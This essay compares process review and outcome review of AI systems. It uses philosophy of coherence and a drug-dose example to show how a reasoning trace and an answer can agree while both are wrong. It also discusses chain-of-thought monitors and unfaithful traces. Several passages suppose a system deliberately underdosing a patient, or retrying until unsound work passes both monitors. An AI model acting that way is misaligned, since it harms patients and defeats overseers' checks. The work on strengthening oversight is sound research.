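# Mutual justification between process review and outcome review of AI systems

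## What process review and outcome review check, and how they come to support each other

Process review judges an AI system's work by the reasoning steps the system gives for it, and outcome review judges the work by its final answer or result. A teacher who reads a pupil's long division line by line is doing process review, while one who only compares the last line with the answer key is doing outcome review. Language models usually give their steps in a reasoning trace (also called a "chain of thought"), the text in which a model writes out its reasoning before or alongside its answer. The reviewer, who passes or flags the work, can be a person or another model. A model that reads traces for this purpose is called a monitor.

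People who use both reviews tend to treat each as evidence for the other. A right answer is some reason to trust the reasoning that led to it, and careful reasoning is some reason to trust the answer. But when nobody has an answer key and one system wrote both the reasoning and the answer, each reviewer can be reassured by the part the other is checking, and both can approve work that is wrong. Philosophers raise a similar worry about coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit and support one another, and about reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit.

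### Two training methods with different blind spots

The distinction comes from work on how to train models. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison, on grade-school arithmetic problems. One of their models learned from final answers alone, while another learned to imitate solutions written by people. The two got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Human raters then checked solutions with right answers and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model, against 11.4% for the imitator. The raters disagreed a good deal, so the size of that gap is uncertain. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model reached the right answer,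 12, but its solution claimed that "there are 2 days in a day".

Checking a solution against an answer key cannot reveal wrong steps if the final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues counted wrong steps only in solutions with right answers, because a simple check of the answer already removes solutions with wrong ones.

The following year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to harder competition mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used about 800,000 human labels on individual steps to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and had it pick the best of many solutions to each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, well ahead of a model trained on final answers. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), added the safety argument that rewarding the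 steps trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse, whereas rewarding the answer may reward a bad process that happens to get it right.

Outcome review was also useful in the same project. When the process reward model gave a high score to a solution with a wrong final answer, the researchers knew it had misjudged at least one step, and they sent such solutions to the human labelers. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in current training methods. Outcome rewards are hard to cheat when the check on the answer is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps helped. Step rewards do show this, but they come from a learned model that can be biased or gamed, so it makes sense to want both.

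However, all of this depended on an answer key. Both sets of problems came with correct final answers that the models under test did not help write.

### The four cases

In this section, reasoning is valid when every step the answer depends on follows from the inputs and earlier steps. Reasoning can be valid or flawed, and the answer can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | Valid reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
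|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Sound work, if the inputs are true as well | Luck, or errors that cancel; an answer key does not catch it |
| **Wrong answer** | Usually a false input; a check on the steps alone does not catch it | Ordinary failure; either review can catch it |

Sound work has a correct answer and reasoning that supports it without a false step. In arithmetic or logic, valid steps from true inputs always lead to a correct answer, so if the steps are valid and the answer is wrong, at least one input was false. Less strict reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer. For example, a doctor can reason well from true findings and still miss the diagnosis.

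The phrase "that the answer rests on" matters because traces contain many abandoned attempts. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) mapped which steps of a trace feed into which others, and found that 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% fed into a right one. A process reviewer who flags every false sentence will therefore reject a lot of good work, but one who is used to ignoring harmless errors may miss a harmful one, especially in fluent prose. In an example from *Beyond Correctness* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, reached the right conclusion to a logic puzzle through two unsupported steps and one that contradicted the premises.

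### A dose that passes both reviews

Take a system that works out how much of a drug a patient should get every eight hours. The calculation needs the patient's clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the body frees of the drug in an hour. As *Pharmacokinetics in children with chronic kidney disease* sets out the rule, the maintenance dose is the concentration that the doctor wants to hold steady, times the clearance, with an allowance for the interval between doses:

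dose = clearance × target concentration × interval

The patient's true clearance is 5 litres an hour, the target concentration is 2 mg per litre and the dosing interval is 8 hours, so the right dose is 5 × 2 × 8 = 80 mg. The system writes 2.5 litres an hour for the clearance, multiplies 2.5 × 2 × 8, and answers 40 mg.

A process reviewer finds the right formula, units that work out to milligrams and a correct multiplication. An outcome reviewer without an answer key naturally recomputes the dose from the figures in the write-up and gets 40 mg. Working backwards doesn't reveal the problem either, since 40 / (2 × 8) gives 2.5, as in the write-up. Both reviews pass because the steps and the answer are consistent with each other. This is false coherence, in which the reasoning, answer and reviews all agree but the work is unsound.

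A reviewer probably could not have spotted the clearance as odd. *Population pharmacokinetics, target attainment and individualized dosing of isavuconazole* estimated clearances of 2.48, 4.09 and 5.42 litres an hour in three small groups of critically ill adults on the same drug, differences that chance could easily produce. Hannam and Anderson (2026), in *Individualising drug therapy in intensive care*, note that variability between such patients is often large and argue that truly individual dosing requires observations of the patient being treated.

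Here those observations settle the matter. On 40 mg every eight hours, a patient who clears 5 litres an hour will average 40 ÷ (5 × 8) = 1 milligram per litre, half the target, and blood samples will show it. *Individualization of piperacillin dosage based on therapeutic drug monitoring* reports a similar case, in which a dosing model that relied on patient characteristics alone overestimated clearance at first, and adding measured concentrations corrected the estimate. The measured clearance is an anchor, meaning evidence that is credible by itself, comes from neither review, and is beyond the influence of the system under review.

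If the system had made a second mistake and misread the interval as 16 hours, it would have written 2.5 × 2 × 16 = 80 mg. The steps would be valid and the dose correct, so even checking it against an answer key would not reveal a problem, but the work would still be unsound because it relies on two mistakes.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied real errors of this sort in *From Scores to Steps*. They had language models do standard clinical calculations from patient notes, and the models' mistakes included using values from the wrong day, such as yesterday's reading of a kidney marker, and values in the wrong unit. Their arithmetic check uses the formula and values that the model extracted, so it would pass the 40 mg calculation. A separate check, which compares the extracted values with the dataset's own annotations, would fail it. With all the checks in place, GPT-4o's accuracy fell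 from 62.7% to 43.6%. A tighter rounding tolerance probably explains part of the fall, but the figures still suggest that answer checks can hide bad steps. Because GPT-4o is an old model, they are little guide to how current models perform.

### Three reasons why two reviews agree

Two reviews may agree because the work is sound. This is often the reason when the reviewers have their own access to the facts.

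The two reviews may also agree because one verdict influenced the other. Lightman and colleagues' labelers saw the correct final answers while judging the steps, because this helped them sort out their own misunderstandings. Uesato and colleagues' annotators saw a full reference solution. In both projects the material was correct and presumably improved the labels. If reviewers saw the system's own answer instead, the same influence would carry any error in that answer into their review of the steps. Wang and colleagues withheld the reference answer from their arithmetic check to avoid this kind of bias.

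Each kind of review can also influence the other through training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method, PRIME, that derives its scores for steps from labels on final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that checking the steps helps a model to judge the answer, then trains the model to check steps by rewarding only correct verdicts on answers. Uesato and colleagues had already seen the two kinds of review overlap unintentionally. Their reward model learned only from whether final answers were right, yet its predictions agreed with human labels on the steps 85% of the time and with the answer labels 77% of the time. They suspected that the model found it easier to recognise a good step than to work out the answer, so a reviewer described as checking outcomes may in fact be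 judging the steps.

Finally, both reviews may depend on material that the system supplied, as in the dosing example. If two pharmacists work in separate rooms, and neither knows what the other decided, both will still approve the 40 mg dose if they rely on the system's write-up. Separating reviewers is a good way to keep them from influencing each other, but it doesn't correct a false input they share. To catch that error, at least one of them has to get the clearance value from another source.

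A reviewer given other material may still not use it well. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three OpenAI models some program code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. The analysis attributed a buffer overflow to null characters embedded in a string. All the functions involved stop at the same null character, so the overflow could not happen in the way described. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human reviews rejected it. Humans judged 34 analyses by three models to be incorrect, and the jury marked only 4 of those as incorrect. Li and colleagues do not attribute this only to a preference for plausible explanations, and they expect newer models to judge better.

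### Fit, faithfulness and correctness

A reviewer who says that the reasoning "checks out" can mean at least three things. The first is fit, which means that the steps lead to the answer as written. The second is faithfulness, the degree to which the reasoning trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. The third is correctness, which means that the answer and the steps are true.

The trace for the dose is wrong, but it could be either faithful or unfaithful. Perhaps the system took a clearance of 2.5 from the wrong line of the patient's notes and calculated 40 mg from it, in which case the trace is faithful. Or perhaps the system started with 40 mg, a common dose in its training data, and filled in the clearance that would yield it, in which case the trace is unfaithful. The text is identical in both cases and fits the dose equally well.

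Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made a related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They warned that an explanation that convinces a judge without reflecting the model's reasoning may be the worst case. The terms are still used inconsistently. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes a grading prompt called "faithfulness" that checks only whether the reasoning forms a coherent derivation of the stated answer, and explicitly allows that answer to be objectively wrong. This tests whether the reasoning fits the answer, so the 40 mg solution would get the top mark.

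Actual faithfulness is harder to establish, because nobody can directly observe how a model reaches its decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies, whose conclusions vary across tasks and models. Strictly speaking, process review checks an account of the process. As Steven Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, the auditor reads a printout and has to hope that it describes the only process going on.

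A model's reasoning trace can leave out something that influenced its answer, even when the answer is right. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave open models hard diagnosis cases with and without a particular fact about the patient, and compared how often the models reached the correct diagnosis. In cases where a model had almost no chance of giving that diagnosis without first writing a trace, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the traces almost never mentioned this influence. A trace may also reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out.

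A separate concept, monitorability, is how well a given reviewer can detect a given property from the trace and the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) instead treats it as an intrinsic property of the model under evaluation, regardless of the monitor, but defining it relative to the reviewer is more useful for review. For example, a pharmacist who knows this patient's clearance will see the error in the 40 mg trace at once, while one who doesn't know it will find no sign of the error.

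In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score traces on whether a person can follow them and whether they contain all the reasoning needed to reach the output. They distinguish both scores from faithfulness and from fit. They score only correct solutions, but the 40 mg trace would do well on both measures because it is short and complete. A monitor's success also doesn't always depend on the trace. In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly sorted all 22 cases by whether a misleading hint had changed the answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

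False coherence can arise without any intention to deceive. If a model misreads a line in the notes and then calculates correctly, its answer will fit the misread input. A system deliberately underdosing the patient could write exactly the same lines, and neither review could distinguish the two cases. Blood samples would reveal the wrong dose in both, as long as the system does not influence the laboratory record.

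## When agreement between two reviews is evidence of correctness

A write-up that gives a clearance of 2.5 litres an hour and a dose of 40 mg is consistent. So is one that gives 5 litres an hour and 80 mg, or 10 litres an hour and 160 mg, but at most one of the three can be right for the patient. For any coherent set of beliefs, other equally coherent sets contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists this as a standard difficulty for coherentism, the "alternative systems objection". Yet people rely on agreement all the time in courts and laboratories, often rightly. The best-known attempt to explain why starts with witnesses.

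### Witnesses who tell the same story

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. No single witness would be persuasive alone. But a false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories, so it is unlikely that several would tell the same false one. Their agreement therefore makes the story very probable.

Lewis attached two conditions. First, the witnesses must not have arranged their story. If arranged agreement counted, reporters who "fudged their stories into agreement" would be serving the truth (Lewis, quoted in Olsson 2002, *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*). Second, each report must have some credibility of its own, however little. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, quotes Lewis's comparison with a novel, whose parts may fit together in great detail without giving anyone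 a reason to believe them.

Laurence BonJour held in 1985 that the witnesses must be independent but don't need any individual credibility. If enough independent witnesses agree, he argued, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth. He thought this would hold even for habitual liars. BonJour needed this stronger claim because he was then defending coherentism, which he later moved away from. If every report must have some credibility of its own, then some justification comes from a source other than coherence.

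If BonJour was right, a company reviewing an AI system could treat agreement between two untested reviewers as evidence that both are reliable, but on Lewis's view someone would first have to show that each review can tell sound work from unsound work at least a little better than chance.

### Why two worthless reports stay worthless

Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that Lewis was right, on a natural reading of the two conditions. His proof covers two witnesses who make the same claim. Olsson extended it to witnesses who make different but related claims, such as that Robert owns a gun and that Robert is a professional criminal. Olsson's version is somewhat closer to reviews, where one reviewer looks at the steps and the other at the answer, but Huemer's simpler version is enough to show how the argument works.

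Let A be the claim that the work is sound and ¬A the claim that it is unsound. Let E₁ be a pass from the process review and E₂ a pass from the outcome review. P(A | E₁) is the probability of A given E₁, and all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Two reports are conditionally independent if, once the truth of the matter is fixed, one tells nothing further about the other:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

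P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A) = P(E₂ | ¬A)

A report has no individual credibility if hearing it alone leaves the probability of the claim unchanged:

P(A | E₁) = P(A)

P(A | E₂) = P(A)

The result takes four steps.

1. Bayes' theorem gives P(A | E₁) = P(E₁ | A) × P(A) / P(E₁). The left side equals P(A), so P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁).
2. P(E₁) is a weighted average of P(E₁ | A) and P(E₁ | ¬A). If one of these equals the average, so does the other. The process review therefore passes sound and unsound work equally often, and the same reasoning applies to the outcome review.
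3. By conditional independence, P(E₁, E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A) = P(E₁) × P(E₂). The calculation for ¬A gives the same product.
4. Two passes are therefore exactly as likely for unsound work as for sound work, and Bayes' theorem returns the probability we started with: P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A).

For example, if two reviewers each decide by tossing a coin, about a quarter of all work will pass both reviews, and that quarter will be no better than the rest.

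A case from Roche shows why BonJour's claim still sounds so plausible. There are ten equally likely suspects, and we have as much reason to think the witnesses are liars as to think they are truth-tellers. The witnesses all independently name Smith, and it seems that Smith probably did it.

These witnesses are quite good evidence, though. Suppose each is equally likely to be a truth-teller or a liar, and a liar picks one of the nine innocent people at random. If Smith is guilty, a witness names him half the time. If he is innocent, a witness names him one time in eighteen. One witness naming Smith raises the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and two independent ones raise it to 0.9. A witness would be worthless here only if he were nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Roche credits this point to Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji. He suggests that BonJour may have meant only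 even odds when he spoke of witnesses without credibility, in which case the theorem doesn't refute him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that reading non-standard.

Agreement in the Smith case is strong evidence largely because there are many possible wrong answers. Two people who independently choose one name out of ten, or one number out of thousands, are unlikely to match by luck. "Pass" has only one alternative, so two passes given without further detail are much more likely to match by chance, and their value as evidence depends almost entirely on the accuracy of the reviews.

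### Huemer's second thoughts

Huemer headed the section containing his 1997 proof "Coherentism refuted". By 2011 he had withdrawn the charge, for reasons that he summarises in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* Conditional independence is there to exclude a witness who simply asks the other one what to say, and he argues that a weaker condition can do that job:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A)

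When neither review has any credibility alone, two passes raise the probability of A if and only if, among work the first review has passed, the second is more likely to pass sound work than unsound work.

The example of the suspects shows how that could happen. Suppose that the two witnesses are either both truth-tellers or both liars, that liars are nine times as likely, and that liars still choose their names separately. The testimony of one such witness is no evidence on its own. But if Smith is guilty, both name him with probability 0.1, and if he is innocent, both name him with probability 0.9 × 1/81, or about 0.011. If both name him, his probability of guilt rises from 0.1 to 0.5. BonJour's effect does occur here, but it depends on the witnesses sharing a character without sharing their errors.

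Huemer noticed an awkward consequence. If reports that are worthless alone become evidence for A when both witnesses make them, then it is also evidence for A when neither does. In the example, Smith's probability creeps up from 0.10 to 0.11 if neither witness names him. To avoid this, Huemer also changed the condition of no individual credibility. On the new version, a pass from one review leaves the probability unchanged when the other review does not pass the work:

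P(A | E₁, ¬E₂) = P(A | E₂, ¬E₁) = P(A)

This is compatible with agreement raising the probability, and the awkward consequence no longer follows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Huemer's new conditions require giving up too much. Conditional independence is a standard tool, fruitful in philosophy and computer science, and the original condition is the usual way to express that a report has no weight. Huemer also shows only that his conditions are compatible with justification by agreement, not that they produce it.

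A simpler problem for anyone who hopes to use untested reviewers is that, under Huemer's revised conditions, each review does have some credibility alone, in the ordinary sense, and somebody still has to establish that it does. Suppose the process review passes the work before the outcome review has reported. If the outcome review will pass it too, the probability that the work is sound is above P(A), and if it won't, the probability is P(A). Until the outcome review reports, the probability is an average over these two cases, so the process review's pass alone puts it above P(A).

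Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the theorem but objects to the lesson Huemer and Olsson drew from it. One night he saw an odd shadow in his young son's room and dismissed it. A day later his son said something like "snake", and a few days after that so did his daughter, who constantly played make-believe about animals. None of these persuaded him at the time, but together they did, and he found a snake after clearing the room of furniture. Poston concludes that people may see the relevance of each report only after noticing that the reports agree. That seems right as a description of how people learn, and it fits the theorem, because he grants that the reports must be individually relevant by the end. The three reports gave him a good reason to search, and finding the snake settled the matter.

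### The numbers for two reviews

Suppose that half of a system's work is sound, so P(A) = 0.5. Each review passes 90% of sound work and 30% of unsound work. Out of 1,000 pieces of work, a single review passes 450 sound and 150 unsound pieces, so work that passes one review is sound with probability 0.75.

If the reviews are conditionally independent, both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the sound work and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the unsound work. That is 405 of the 500 sound pieces and 45 of the 500 unsound ones, so the probability that a piece is sound rises to 0.90 when both reviews pass it.

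If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, sound work passes both reviews with probability 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.855, and unsound work with probability 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.195. The probability that work passing both reviews is sound is then 0.81. If the second reviewer always copies, the probability stays at 0.75.

| Relation between the reviews | Sound work that passes both | Unsound work that passes both | Probability that the work is sound, given two passes |
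|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent | 81% | 9% | 0.90 |
| Second copies first half the time | 85.5% | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| Second always copies first | 90% | 30% | 0.75 |
| System gets unsound work past both as often as sound work | 81% | 81% | 0.50 |

The last row describes a system that can make unsound work pass both reviews as often as sound work does, for instance by retrying until it succeeds. Passing both reviews is then no evidence that the work is sound, and someone who still assumes the reviews are independent will put the probability that it is sound at 0.90 when it should be 0.50.

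Dependence between the reviews can't by itself produce the result in the last row. If each review still passes 90% of sound work and 30% of unsound work, at least 80% of sound work must pass both and at most 30% of unsound work can, so the probability is about 0.73 even with the worst possible overlap. For it to fall to 0.50, the reviews must also become individually worse at judging this system's work. Keeping the reviewers apart therefore protects against the results in the middle rows of the table but may do little to prevent the one in the last row.

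The share of work that is sound before review also matters. If only one piece in ten is sound, a piece that passes two independent reviews has a 0.50 probability of being sound, the same as an unreviewed piece when half the work is sound.

Frequent agreement between two reviews doesn't show that one copied the other, because good independent reviews also agree often when both respond to the same facts. In the first row of the table, the second review passes 60% of all work and 75% of the work that the first has passed, without any copying. Checking whether the reviews are conditionally independent requires knowing which work was sound and seeing whether the reviews' mistakes coincide. Researchers can test AI reviewers for shared errors in this way.

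### Whether a better fit means a higher probability

So far we have treated two reviews as either agreeing or disagreeing, but the parts of a real write-up fit together to varying degrees. A better fit may seem to make the write-up more likely to be true, other things being equal.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield attacked this idea in 1994 with a detective story, which Olsson retells in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2018). A detective has strong evidence against Mr. Dunnit, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. Then the detective learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. The detective's account is now much more coherent, but it also contains more claims, any of which could be false, so the account as a whole is less likely to be true.

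Luc Bovens and Olsson answered in 2002 that this argument leaves out the fact that somebody reported the extra claim. If the new report comes from a reliable and independent source, the longer story can be more probable than the shorter one was before the report. This answer works for detectives, but the dosing system may have no independent source for a claim it adds. Suppose it adds that the patient's kidneys are failing, which would explain a clearance of only 2.5 litres an hour and make the write-up more coherent. A kidney specialist's separate record of the diagnosis would support the write-up, but if the system merely wrote the sentence, a reviewer has one more claim to check.

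The question that remained was whether coherence helps in good conditions, when the sources are independent and each has some credibility. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann gave a negative answer in 2003, and Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, set out a compact proof. They consider n sources that report one claim each. Let aᵢ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the n claims are false. Let x be the rate at which a source reports a false claim divided by the rate at which it reports a true one. The probability that all the claims are true, given all the reports, is then

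a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

For the two independent reviews, x is 0.3/0.9, or one third. Since both report the same claim, a₀ and a₂ are each 0.5 and a₁ is zero, and the formula gives 0.90 as before.

Next they compare two stories of three claims each. They hold fixed the independence of the sources, their reliability (which they define as 1 − x) and the initial probability that the whole story is true, which is 0.05 for both.

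| | None false | One false | Two false | All three false | Result at reliability 0.9 | Result at reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Story T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

T is more likely to be true when the sources are reliable, and S is more likely to be true when they are less reliable. This follows from the powers of x. Reliable sources hardly ever make two mistakes together, so nearly all the risk comes from the "one false" column, where S does worse. Less reliable sources make double mistakes fairly often, and T has 0.70 in the column for double mistakes.

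A measure of coherence depends only on the claims and their joint probability, so it ranks S and T the same way however reliable the sources are. If it ranks S higher, it is wrong at a reliability of 0.9, and if it ranks T higher, it is wrong at 0.5. A tie also fails, because Bovens and Hartmann require equally coherent stories to be equally probable when the rest is equal. Every possible measure therefore fails, however coherence is defined.

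Stories of only two claims escape this version of the proof. Once the reliability and the initial probability of the whole story are fixed, the existing measures do rank pairs correctly. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, closed most of that gap with a different proof, for two witnesses who report the very same claim H. Each witness is either fully reliable or reports H at random, with a probability equal to that of H itself, and nobody knows which. If h is the initial probability of H and r the probability that a witness is reliable, two agreeing reports give

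P(H | E₁, E₂) = (h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

Olsson holds r fixed and lets h vary. If r is 0.5, agreement raises the probability of an unlikely claim (h = 0.1) to 0.93 and of an even one (h = 0.5) to 0.90. If r is 0.1, it raises them to only 0.33 and 0.60. When the witnesses have a fair chance of being reliable, their agreement on something improbable is unlikely to be luck, so it is strong evidence that they are reliable. When they are probably guessing, the claim's low initial probability matters more. Any measure that gives the two cases different degrees of coherence will therefore be wrong for some value of r, and a measure that never distinguishes such cases is no help here. Letting h vary is open to challenge, but Olsson argues that initial probability is too closely tied to coherence to count as one of the "other things" that have to be equal.

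Huemer disputes the set-up of both proofs. He would also hold fixed the initial probability of each claim, and he denies that coherence depends only on what the reports contain. He argues that two reports from one witness can have the same content as one report from each of two witnesses, but only the second pair supports the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding enough things fixed will make coherence track truth by definition. That is a fair worry about the philosophical project, but Huemer's example of the repeating witness is probably the most useful part of the debate for someone auditing an AI system.

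The theorems rule out a general-purpose coherence score that would use only the contents of write-ups to rank them by their probability of being true, without information about the sources. They don't affect the table of review numbers, where two credible and independent passes still raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

Some weaker links between coherence and truth remain. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann propose to call one story more coherent than another only if it gives a larger share of the possible boost in confidence at every level of source reliability. They accept that this leaves some pairs of stories unranked. Staffan Angere argues in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification* (2007) that coherence can be a fallible indication of probability. In his computer simulations, higher coherence usually came with higher probability under almost all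 the established measures of coherence. This helps explain why people can often trust coherent stories without being misled, but it is little help in judging stories that somebody has revised to make them cohere.

Incoherence is still a useful warning sign. If the steps of a calculation lead to 80 mg and the stated answer is 40 mg, something in the write-up is false, however reliable its author. Agreement between the steps and the answer doesn't guarantee that either is correct. Disagreement between reviewers is less decisive than a contradiction in the work, since one reviewer may be mistaken, but in the independent case above, one pass and one failure lower the probability of sound work to 0.30. A reviewer can therefore take a contradiction seriously, but its absence is only weak evidence that the work is correct, particularly when the system could have found and removed it before the review.

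### When one author supplies both reports

Lewis's witnesses each observed the events separately. Bovens and Hartmann describe two ways witnesses can lack this independence, using a murder in which the evidence points to the butler. The witnesses may have conferred, or they may all have seen only one fact, such as the murderer wearing a butler's jacket. From the jacket, one might infer that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between their reports then adds no support, even though they never conferred. An outcome reviewer who recalculates the dose from the clearance in the write-up is in the same position as the witness who inferred the knife.

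This breaks conditional independence even if the reviewers never communicate. Suppose that a quarter of the system's unsound write-ups are polished and consistent, and pass each review 90% of the time, as sound work does. The other three quarters are clumsy and pass each review 10% of the time. Each review then passes 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of unsound work, as before, so testing the reviews separately would not reveal the dependence. But the reviews' mistakes now tend to fall on the same write-ups. Unsound work passes both reviews 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 21% of the time instead of 9%, and the probability that work passing both is sound falls from 0.90 to 0.79.

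The individual credibility of the reviews can fail next. The 30% figure depends on the mix of work. If the system gets better at writing consistently, or if training rewards it for doing so, the smooth share of unsound work grows. When that share reaches one half, each review passes 50% of unsound work, and the probability that work passed by both reviews is sound is 0.66. When all the unsound work is smooth, each review passes 90% of it, and that probability falls to 0.50. This can happen without any change in the reviewers, and their old test results are still accurate for the old work.

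The clause about other things being equal has the same problem. Olsson argued for holding reliability fixed partly because it is separable from coherence, since a witness can become more or less reliable without changing how well the stories fit together. That is reasonable for witnesses to a robbery, but when a system learns to produce better-fitting write-ups, the same improvement may make the write-ups more coherent and the reviews less reliable. In that case, nobody can compare more coherent work with less coherent work while holding the reliability of the reviews fixed.

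Huemer's weaker condition gives a practical way to check what a second review is worth. The odds that the work is sound, after both reviews have passed it, are

(odds after the first pass) × P(E₂ | E₁, A) / P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A)

If the outcome reviewer only repeats the process reviewer's check of the arithmetic behind the 40 mg dose, the second pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the dose is correct. A pass from a reviewer who measures the drug in the patient's blood has a ratio much greater than 1, so it raises those odds considerably.

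## What reflective equilibrium requires besides fit

A reviewer who trusts the 40 mg dose because of the steps behind it, and trusts the steps because they lead to a sensible dose, is reasoning in a circle. Reflective equilibrium, the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, looks similar, since people who use it justify general principles by their particular judgments and the judgments by the principles. Its defenders have had to explain why the circle is harmless, and their best explanations rely on more than agreement between principles and judgments.

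### Adjusting rules to cases and cases to rules

Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium, before it had that name, in *The New Riddle of Induction*, where he asked how people justify rules of logic. On his account, they accept an inference because it follows a valid rule, and they accept a rule because it yields inferences they are willing to make. When a rule and an inference conflict, they give up whichever they are less attached to. Goodman admitted that this looks circular but called the circle "a virtuous one", and he held that rules and inferences need no justification beyond their agreement with each other.

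However, Goodman was justifying rules of inference. He pointed out that a deduction can be valid even when its conclusion is false, since we can see that the deduction follows the rules without knowing the facts. The 40 mg calculation is such a deduction. Later in the same lecture, Goodman observed that establishing one part of a compound claim leaves less of it unsettled, but may not make the other parts any more credible. Similarly, a reviewer who confirms the multiplication has less left to check, but has learned hardly anything about the patient's clearance.

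John Rawls named the method and brought it into ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that he began with "considered judgments", which people make when they are calm and well informed and have no stake in the result. They then look for principles that account for these judgments. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) takes an example from Rawls in which the plausible principle that it is just to do whatever the majority wants conflicts with the judgment that no majority may override a person's freedom of conscience. Rawls kept the judgment and revised the principle, but in another case he might have revised the judgment, because he treated even firm convictions as only provisionally fixed.

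In narrow reflective equilibrium, people find principles that match most of their existing judgments and adjust the few that don't fit. Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred a wide version, in which people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics.

Daniels added that background theories must have some support of their own. Suppose a woman judges that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts this as a principle. She then adds two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own free choice, and that nobody ever chooses freely. Together these also support her principle. But if her only reason for denying free choice is her original judgment, she has counted that judgment twice. Daniels's "independence constraint" requires that the judgments behind the background theories differ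 from those that support the principle directly.

Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, defends this rule against the complaint that people could satisfy it by holding some judgments in reserve. He answers that a judgment that bears on the principle counts in assessing that principle and can't be used again as background. Similarly, hospital staff who calculate a patient's clearance from Monday's blood sample need a different sample for a separate check on the dose.

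Michael DePaul thought the rule superfluous, since anyone who constructed her background beliefs from her moral judgments would not be following the method. That is fair for a sincere person thinking alone, but a reviewer is looking at someone else's work, where double counting can be hard to see. For example, the dosing system might add that patients on this ward tend to clear drugs slowly. This looks like background knowledge, but if the system inferred it from its own earlier estimates, it gives those estimates no new support.

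### From moral judgments to reviews

Reviewers could use the same method to improve their standards over many cases.

| In ethics | In review | In the dosing case |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Standards for reasoning | Pass a dose if the formula, units and arithmetic are right |
| Considered judgments | Verdicts on particular answers | This dose is too low for this patient |
| Background theories | Knowledge of the subject and of the system | How kidneys clear drugs, and how often models copy the wrong line of the notes |

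Suppose a hospital's pharmacists start with the standard in the table and pass the 40 mg dose. Blood samples then show half the target concentration. They conclude that the dose was too low and amend the standard to require that someone trace the clearance to a measurement from the patient. The adjustment can also go the other way. A pharmacist who feels that 160 mg is far too much for another patient may drop her objection when she learns that his measured clearance is 10 litres an hour.

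This is a sensible way to run a review team, but it differs from checking whether one reasoning trace fits one answer. The pharmacists compare a general standard with verdicts on many patients, and any of those verdicts might conflict with it. In a single write-up, the system derived the answer from the steps, or perhaps the steps from the answer, so the two were likely to agree before anyone checked.

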